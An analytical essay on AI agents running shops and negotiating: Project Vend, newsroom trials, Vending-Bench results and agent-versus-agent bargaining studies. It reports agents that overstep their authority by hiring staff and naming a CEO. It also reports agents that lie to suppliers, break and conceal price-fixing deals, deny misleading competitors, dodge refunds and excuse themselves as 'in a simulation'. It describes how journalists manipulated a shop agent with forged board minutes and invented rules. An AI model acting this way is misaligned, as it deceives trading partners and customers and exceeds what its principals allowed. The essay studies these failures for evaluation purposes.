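Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report from December, describes many changes that Anthropic and Andon Labs made for the second phase of the office shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. The inventory system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Claudius could use a web browser to compare suppliers, keep records on its customers and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer's request for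 it.

The shopkeeper also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Cash's rules banned pricing anything below a 50% margin. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise and made a decent profit on much of it, including some types of tungsten cube. Making a profit on the cubes became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them itself.

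The shop mostly stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin, and it expanded to New York and London. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

Cash was lenient, though. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Cash, and points out that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

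Replacing discounts with refunds can cost more than it saves. A 25% discount on a $4 item costs the shop $1, while a full refund costs it $4. If the shop gave 100 discounts and 10 refunds on such items before Cash, they cost it $140. Cutting the discounts to 20 and raising the refunds to 30 would also cost $140. If the shop originally gave more than one refund for every ten discounts, the change would have left it worse off, leaving aside free items and store credits. Anthropic gives only the changes, not the counts, so the total cost may have risen or fallen. The shop may also have owed some of the refunds because the orders never arrived.

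### Who gets credit for the 80%

The number of discounts a shop gives is the number of requests multiplied by the share it grants. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so requests were falling too. If requests fell by half, an 80% drop in discounts means the share granted fell by 60%. If requests fell by 80%, Claudius was as easy to persuade as before.

The manager, Cash, approved 89% of requests, so it can't have blocked most of the discounts. Having to ask might still have reduced them, since Claudius may not have bothered or may have refused the customer itself. Claudius may also have asked Cash for refunds or credits in cases it would once have settled with a discount code. It also had better prompts by then, which Anthropic says helped with its tendency to give unwise discounts.

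Anthropic didn't introduce the new models, tools, instructions and staff in clearly separate steps either. It says there was no sharp line between the phases and that it kept adjusting the setup throughout. Customers at the new offices may also have asked for different things from the earlier customers.

Anthropic judged that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. This is easy to believe for the cubes, because Claudius had been quoting prices without knowing its costs. Its prices also went up and its delivery estimates got longer, as expected if the procedures were working. But a seller who knows that a snack costs $2 can still sell it for $2.25 to a customer who would have paid $3, so the procedures explain the end of the losing weeks better than they explain the fall in discounts.

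A fair comparison would require sending the same requests, in random order, to copies of the shopkeeper that differ in only one respect, such as the model or the manager. This test would be cheap to run, but scripted customers would be less inventive than Anthropic's employees.

### Onions and an election

Most of phase two's remaining failures did not involve snack prices. A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

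Cash got the $0.65 figure by taking the midpoint of one supplier's quote of $0.50 to $0.80. The shop would lose $60 if the price was $0.80 and gain $60 if it was $0.50, so the deal was at best an even bet on the price of onions, and the shop received no fee for taking it. The deal was also illegal under the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans contracts of this kind in the US. When another employee mentioned this, Cash cancelled the deal and apologised for the overreach.

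Claudius, the agent running the vending business, was easily talked into and out of business decisions. It pursued an onion derivatives contract at one employee's suggestion, then dropped it after a single message. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when someone told it that it had no authority to employ people.

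While employees were voting on a name for the new manager, one of them, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without offering evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO of the business. The people running the project had to take back control and give the job to Cash.

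A false claim to speak for an agent's principal can change the agent's reservation price, as a lie about the goods can. The principal sets that price, so an agent that believes the claim could follow an instruction to lower it to zero.

### Seventy journalists

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did this twice. In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent the newsroom a shop with a starting balance of $1,000, and the journalists tried the setups from both phases over three weeks. Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the machine, describes the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

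The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. It refused to sell cigarettes, expressed misgivings about underwear and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", during which everything would be free.

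Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then made up a company rule and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of the PlayStation, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

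The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, ended the free promotion and went back to refusing price cuts. Long then produced a forged document saying that the business existed to bring joy to the Journal's employees, and forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared fabricated and looked like attempted fraud, and Cash told it not to obey them without confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

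Recognising the forgery did not protect the shop, because Cash then reasoned its way from the right answer to the wrong one. Cash could reason for as long as it needed before answering, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 had to commit to its losing acceptances before reasoning about them.

The number of attempts matters a lot. If every message had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 140 messages would succeed about 76% of the time. Real messages aren't independent, and an agent might become more or less likely to refuse as they accumulate, but even a shopkeeper that refuses 99% of the time could still lose heavily if one success makes the whole stock free. Few people would spend hours on this for a bag of chips, but a buyer's software agent could do it for very little money.

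The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs offered a different explanation for the collapse, which is that Claudius's context window may have filled up. As instructions and conversations pile up, the model finds it harder to keep track of its goals and rules. This fits with the strict start, but the first version faced a longer history and a much bigger crowd at once. Restarting Claudius with an empty history in front of the same 70 people would have separated the two. (Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic gives its ordinary users.)

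The trial isn't a clean test of phase two's improvements either, because the journalists had practiced on the old version for a week before they tried the new one.

### Training for helpfulness

Anthropic's main explanation for the discounts is that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to give users what they asked for. In the first report, Anthropic offers this as speculation. In the second, it suspects that this training caused many of the agents' problems, and compares their business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice.

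Andon Labs had used six language models by August 2025, including some from OpenAI, and found all its agents very sycophantic: they flattered and indulged their users. In all its examples of apparent deception, an agent invented something to please a customer, such as a four-person pricing team with names and job titles. The sycophancy is therefore unlikely to come from a fault in one model. Agents running on other companies' models were sycophantic too, which makes it less likely that Claudius gave in because its customers worked for its maker.

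But every model in these shops had been trained as an assistant, so there is no model without that training to compare them with. Anthropic didn't train a model specifically for shopkeeping in either phase. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained tougher sellers, which shows that training can make a model drive a harder bargain, but not that training for helpfulness had made it soft.

Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal was effective against a stream of exploitative requests. A reminder would help an agent torn between its customers and its profits, but it would help just as much if the agent had lost track of the goal in a long conversation. The finding therefore supports the helpfulness and context-window explanations about equally.

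The Irn-Bru offer is the hardest case to explain by Claudius's helpfulness. Accepting it would have pleased the customer and earned the shop $85, so a helpful assistant and a greedy shopkeeper should both have said yes. Helpfulness might still explain the discounts, but Claudius must have missed this sale for some other reason.

### The shops of 2026

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the vending machine at Anthropic had been doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better after a year. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives no sales or discount figures to support this, and Petersson has an obvious interest in saying the machine did well.

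The same article describes a more useful test. About 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. One of them had Claude forge a letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff, to make a request look official. Vendo rejected it. However, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then rushed to order everything the night before the conference. Vendo still did better than Cash, which accepted forged minutes, but its trial was short, and Lichtenberg doesn't mention anyone asking it for a discount.

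An agent named Luna manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on April 10, 2026. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Customers pick up a telephone to buy from it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how a customer named Elliot Lee tried unsuccessfully to bargain over a $75 hoodie. Luna wouldn't reveal its margins or explain its prices in detail, and it deflected some of his questions to an "assistant". Lee said that it held up better than he had expected.

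Lee's one failed attempt to haggle is a small sample, and he had no colleagues in a shared channel whose discounts he could cite. Still, Claudius at Anthropic would very likely have given him a discount code.

Luna lost money anyway. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that Luna's starting $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter blamed the stock, which nobody seemed to want, and found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. A shop with so few customers has few chances to give discounts, and holding out for $75 doesn't help if the hoodie doesn't sell.

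Problems of judgement also dominate the accounts of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona would be a poor test of the helpfulness explanation. Daily Sabah reports that Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably but also to be friendly and easygoing, so a discount there might only show that it was following instructions.

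In San Francisco, Luna repeated one of Claudius's old problems by failing to follow its own policy. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy, which it had written and then forgotten. Until the reminder, an onlooker could easily have mistaken this lapse for leniency. Claudius may have had the same kind of lapse when it returned to discounts within days of abolishing them.

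## Running a simulated shop for a year among hostile suppliers

A simulation makes it easy to test different models with the same customers, which is impossible in Project Vend. Andon Labs has built one called Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine on its own. In the first version, models failed mostly through their own mistakes, which can happen even when every trading partner is honest. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

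Vending-Bench 2, released later in 2025, added the dishonest partners. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco that costs $2 a day. It finds wholesalers by searching the web, orders from them by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

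Some suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices, or by offering one deal and then switching to a worse one. Honest suppliers also charge as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, reliable wholesalers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, excluding the value of unsold stock, and is usually averaged over five runs.

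### The price of a drink

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, tested in late 2025, trusted its suppliers too much. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, describes it paying $2.40 wholesale for drinks to resell at $2.50 to $3.00, without checking other suppliers' prices. At $2.50, it would have to sell 20 drinks to cover each day's $2 fee. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tested around the same time, bargained or looked for another supplier.

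A run from September 2026 shows what bargaining and looking elsewhere can be worth. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 asked a supplier for sodas at $1.00 each, was refused, and paid $1.35. Soon afterwards, on day 6, it wrote to a competing supplier and claimed that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched that price. If every drink sells for $2.50, the three purchases compare as follows:

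| Purchase | Cost per drink | Profit per drink |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 accepts a high quote | $2.40 | $0.10 |
| Opus 5.5 pays its first supplier's price | $1.35 | $1.15 |
| Opus 5.5 changes supplier | $1.00 | $1.50 |

The drinks may have differed in size, so the table shows roughly how much was at stake but isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

A drink bought for $2.40 still sells at a profit, so software that blocks sales below cost would allow the purchase. The loss is visible only in comparison with another wholesaler's price, which the agent never requested. If another wholesaler would have charged $1.35, GPT-5.1 overpaid by $1.05 per drink.

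Asking for another quote also costs little. According to the same summary, the simulation charges agents $100 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a 500-token email costs 5 cents. An agent that restocks all year can save on every later order if it finds a lower price, whereas a shopper buying one meal saves only once. A price 5 cents lower per drink saves $250 over 5,000 drinks. Under the search rule in *BEACON*, such an agent should hold out for a very good price before it settles on a regular supplier.

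Opus 5.5 may not have needed the lie. One supplier refused $1.00 and a different one accepted it, and the second might have agreed to that price if Opus had just asked.

### Opus 4.8 and the scammers

The best score on the leaderboard has risen by about $822 a month since the benchmark began, but some developers' newer models have scored lower than their older ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was better than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's capability tests but much worse at running the simulated vending machine.

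Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. For a drink that sells at $2.50, paying $2 instead of $1 cuts the profit from $1.50 to 50 cents.

The thirtyfold increase in fraud losses is hard to interpret without the dollar amounts. If Opus 4.7 lost $20 a year, Opus 4.8 lost a minor $600, but if Opus 4.7 lost $200, Opus 4.8 lost $6,000. If the run with the membership payment was one of the five that Andon Labs averaged, that payment alone lowered the average balance by about $1,800.

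Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on pre-release testing, explains that the company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, then discovered that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8. The new model stopped deceiving people in the simulation, but it was "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating good deals with other agents.

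This resembles what Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen3-8B to haggle and its honesty scores fell. However, the system card also gives scores at two levels of reasoning effort, and these suggest that the missing training is only part of the story:

| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 ended the year almost $8,000 behind Opus 4.7 at max effort, but only about $2,200 behind at high effort. Anthropic removed the training from the model as a whole, so something else must explain why the higher effort setting helped Opus 4.7 and hurt Opus 4.8.

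Andon Labs suspects memory. At max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at high effort, so it filled its context window more often. Each time, the software had to compact the history to make room, and this happened more than twice as often. An agent that forgets which wholesaler cheated it can fall for the same wholesaler again. (Petersson had found no clear link between full context windows and failures, but in much older models with different problems.)

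Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.8 spent more on tokens at max effort. If the charge of $100 per million tokens covers reasoning, 28 million extra tokens would account for the entire $2,795 drop from high to max effort. The token bills from those runs would show how much of the money went to reasoning and how much went to suppliers.

The training that Anthropic removed also combined business skills with resistance to adversaries, and the system card doesn't separate their effects. In principle, the two are easy to separate. An agent needs suspicion to refuse to wire money to a fraudulent wholesaler, but it doesn't need to be dishonest, and it can turn down a $9,000 membership without lying. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business ability while keeping the model ethical.

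### Agents that cheat their suppliers

By September 2026, some agents were exploiting the suppliers. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose.

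On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 systematically understated its past costs to a new supplier. It sent a long list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged "for months". The agent had bought from that distributor for about three weeks, and every price on the list was 78% to 80% of the real one. For example, it listed a can of Coca-Cola at $0.95 when it had been paying about $1.20.

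Grok 4.7 told a smaller lie. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 for soft drinks to match $2.45, then told another supplier it was already paying $2.45. Its notes also included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

The lies about prices probably reduced suppliers' profits rather than making them sell at a loss, since a supplier that knows its cost can refuse to sell below it. Keeping goods without paying for them is worse, because the supplier gets nothing for them.

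An agent that lies well can still overpay. On day 303, Grok 4.7 was paying $2.55 for drinks that may have been much like the ones Opus 5.5 got for $1.00 on day 6. If they were, a successful lie about $2.45 would have saved Grok 10 cents but left it paying $1.45 above a price some supplier would accept.

The balances don't suggest that an agent has to deceive suppliers to do well:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct towards suppliers |
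|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | did not lie |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | lied |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | lied |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | did not lie |

Honest models rank at both the top and bottom of the table. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a competing distributor when dealing with a supplier, but still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

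Individual lies may well be profitable. Claude World describes how Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It had in fact been buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. But GPT-6 Astra's result makes it hard to argue that an agent must cheat its suppliers to avoid being cheated by them.

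### One cent below the agreed price

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other, so an agent can also lose money by believing a competitor.

In July 2026, Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, in the same game, where all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

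A penny matters because customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest option. Suppose they want 300 drinks a day. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 drinks and makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it makes $192 and the other two make nothing. Sol's competitors could limit the damage by checking its price, which is public. An agent that makes the promise and then stops checking could lose $65 a day for as long as it trusts Sol.

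Opus 5 exploited that kind of trust for longer. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and hid this for a week while undercutting Kimi. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts eleven agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi.

Kimi finished the game with about $3,200, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $7,400 for Sol. It is tempting to put the difference down to Kimi's trust in the other two, but Kimi was probably a weaker shopkeeper to begin with. In September it was still not among the ten best models playing alone, the last of which averaged $7,343. Nor did breaking the most promises win the game. (Some reports name Opus 5 as the winner, including Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), which credits it with $11,182. That figure is its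 average from playing alone.)

Bad advice is harder to check than a price. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 steered its Arena competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. An agent that followed this advice would overpay on every order, as GPT-5.1 did, until it asked another supplier for a quote. But an agent whose competitor seems helpful has less reason to think it needs a second quote.

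### "Whatever it takes"

An agent in Vending-Bench has unusual reasons to behave badly. It is told that it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year, and commentators have quoted a version of the instructions telling it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. On this view, inventing a rival quote is part of the game, like bluffing in poker, and is weak evidence of how the model would treat a real wholesaler.

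The instruction to maximise profit surely matters, and it may give a model an excuse to deceive, but it doesn't make every model lie. GPT-6 Astra was also playing for the highest balance, and achieved it without lying. Opus 4.8 didn't lie either.

Many of the models also realise that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Yet it also ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization". Unlike someone playing a video game, a model has to guess whether its situation is real, and one that excuses its behaviour whenever it guesses "simulation" could one day be wrong in a real shop.

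When Opus 4.8 turned down one price agreement, its stated reason was that the plan was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that the model seemed to fear bad consequences more than it objected on ethical grounds. It joined other price-fixing agreements, though less often than earlier Claude models did. Its restraint might not carry over to a setting where it expects no penalty.

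The objection is much weaker against the agents' losses. An agent told to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance should refuse a worthless $9,000 membership, so the instruction can't excuse the payment. If anything, it makes the payment stronger evidence of exploitability, because the model was cheated while trying to make as much money as possible.

Simulation awareness could bias the losses in either direction. A model that suspects a test may expect planted fraud and be warier than it would be with a real supplier, so Vending-Bench would understate the danger. Or it may be careless because the money is imaginary. Andon Labs could at least measure the effect of the instructions by running the same models with an added rule to be honest and comparing how much money they send to fraudulent suppliers. If the losses stayed the same, that would mean the models' own deception had not been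 protecting them.

### What goes into a balance

GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 was still the best score on September 24, 2026. That is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in a year. The $63,000 figure, which Epoch AI repeats in its description of the benchmark, is not the result of a person playing the game.

Overpaying suppliers is unlikely to account for most of the gap. If Astra resold its goods at twice what it paid for them, getting all its stock for free would have roughly doubled its profit to a little over $30,000, less than half of $63,000. The rest of the gap would have to come from selling more goods or charging better prices.

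An agent's final balance also can't show whether suppliers exploited it. Suppose one agent buys 10,000 drinks at $1.50 each and another buys 20,000 at $2.00. If both sell everything at $2.50, each balance grows by $10,000 before other costs. The second agent is better at selling, but if it could also have paid $1.50, it overpaid its suppliers by $10,000.

Some of Opus 4.8's failures did not involve a trading partner. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Both habits lowered its balance, as the scams did. Andon Labs says that the top models tend to find good prices and also keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. A rising score may therefore reflect better stocking as much as better buying.

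Refunds also distort the score. An agent that pays every refund request may be easy to cheat, if customers are making up their complaints, or it may be honest about faulty goods, but its balance falls either way. Opus 4.6 refused to pay, which helped its score whether or not the customers were right. According to Claude World, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year because it had saved hundreds of dollars.

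*AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents run vending businesses, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and points to newer tests that trace gains and losses to individual actions. For exploitability, useful measures would be the money sent to fraudulent suppliers and the gap between each price paid and the lowest price any available supplier would have accepted. Andon Labs built the suppliers, so it is well placed to calculate both. It has compared fraud losses for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the leaderboard gives only balances, so it doesn't show how much Astra lost to scammers while setting its record.

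## Stronger and weaker agents trading for real people

Vending-Bench agents trade simulated drinks on behalf of a simulated owner. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents sell their real belongings, and Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker agent. The weaker agents got worse prices, usually by a few dollars, and there is little sign that the employees they represented noticed.

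### Four copies of one market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each person also got a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

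The agents traded in a Slack channel. Software called on them in random order to list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. They couldn't consult the people they represented, even before a final sale.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and nobody knew which until after a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

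The random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own agents, because someone who pays for a better model may also own nicer things.

### The same bike at two prices

The true value of a second-hand item is unknown, so a high price might only reflect the item's quality. Anthropic therefore compared prices for the same item across markets. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 for the ruby and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and lowered its price.

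Most of the gaps were far smaller. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold both times, once by Opus and once by Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic also fitted a regression to all 782 sales in the four markets to separate the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

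These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. They are about a fifth of the median price, $12, but the mean is the fairer comparison because the differences are averages over cheap and expensive items alike. The average participant sold between two and three items per market and bought as many. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus cost a person about $15.

Some of that may not come from haggling. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but not the deals, so an Opus agent may have found more eager buyers. The raw averages are even harder to interpret. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the regression's estimate of the effect of the buyer's model, so the two groups of buyers were probably buying different things.

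Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, when the average person took part in between five and six. But better agents did not clearly increase the total number of deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186, while the other three averaged 199. One market is weak evidence, but the Opus agents may have been making deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

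Even the stronger model was a fairly soft negotiator. In the $65 bike sale, both agents ran on Opus, and the buyer's agent had said in its first post that it could spend up to $100 on a bike. The seller asked for about $75 instead of the full $100, the buyer offered $55, and they settled halfway.

### What people noticed

Before learning which market was real, participants saw their results from all four and ranked them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be chance.

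Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That is probably right, but the evidence is weak. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's results for the preference to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all users would prefer the Opus results, a sample of this size would show a significant preference only about half the time.

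The fairness ratings have a different problem. Anthropic describes the scale as running from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, rather than the participant and the other person, then Haiku's bad sales and bad purchases would largely cancel out in the average.

People also had good reasons to care about something other than price. They ended up with different items in the four markets, and someone who really wanted a bike should prefer the market where they got one, even if it cost them $15 more overall.

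However, the participants could notice the difference more easily than ordinary customers could. The bike's seller could see both prices, $38 and $65. A customer with only one agent would see the $38 and wouldn't know that another agent could have got more.

### Asking for a tough negotiator

Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard and start with a lowball offer. Others wanted to seem nice to their coworkers. Claude used the interviews to classify who had asked for aggression, and asking for it made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the gap was about $1. If anything, aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers.

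Anthropic says that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but the estimates are too rough to establish that for buyers. The reported figures imply that the 56 cents has a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic randomised the models.

The kind of instruction probably matters too. The MERIT prompt raised buyers' profits, probably because it told them to think about the seller's costs. "Be aggressive" contains no such advice, and it can backfire, according to Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In the tournament it describes, which was studied at MIT, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to reach an impasse, and warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes.

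### Five models and 15,000 haggles

Project Deal compared two models from one company. In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement, as relayed in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), named neither the models nor the winner. The analysis is almost certainly the one in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), since most of them are at Yale and the numbers of negotiations and models match.

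Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 25 pairings. Every pairing haggled over the same 600 listings, drawn from Craigslist and Amazon price data. In 400 of them, some price would have benefited both sides, and in the other 200, none would have. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. Agents made binding offers through a separate tool, so nobody had to work out from the chat whether a price was an offer.

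In the 400 listings where a good deal was possible, the models got these shares of the available surplus, counting a failed negotiation as zero:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 ranked first in both roles and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second, while the order of the other three models depended on the role. All five models date from 2025, so the ranking does not show which agent to use now.

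Sellers usually did better than buyers, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the seller's posting the first price. When o3 played itself, the seller got 67.7% of the surplus. When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it got 88.4%. On a deal with $100 of surplus, Flash's principal would keep $11.60, while a principal using o3 would keep $32.30 against the same seller. Using the weaker buyer therefore costs the principal $20.70, and the rest of the seller's advantage comes from o3's strength in that role.

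Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it failed to close 13.6% of its deals, compared with 2% for o3, which conceded the least. Flash also did worst on cheap goods. Its share was 17% for the fifth of items worth least to the buyer and 30% for the fifth worth most, while o3's stayed between 44% and 50% throughout. This matters because people are likely to let an agent make small purchases without checking them.

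A model's share against one opponent poorly predicts its share against another. Liang and Xu reached the same view from 1,440 supply-contract negotiations between different companies' flagship models. All the negotiations ended in agreement. They describe bargaining advantage as a property of the pairing rather than of the individual model.

The weaker side can also be a person. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used scenarios from an MBA negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or beat business-school students with a semester of training. Someone who distrusts agents and negotiates without one may still be out-bargained by the other side's agent.

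### From a poor price to a loss

Flash's principal got $11.60 of a possible $100, which is still better than no deal. But a strong opponent did real damage in the 200 listings without a good price, where any deal makes someone worse off.

Bergemann and colleagues report how often each model sold below its cost, overall and to o3. The rates convert to 55 losing sales in 5,000 negotiations, 50 of them to o3. GPT-4.1 made 23 of the losing sales and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 19, all to o3. Neither sold below cost in 800 negotiations with the other four buyers.

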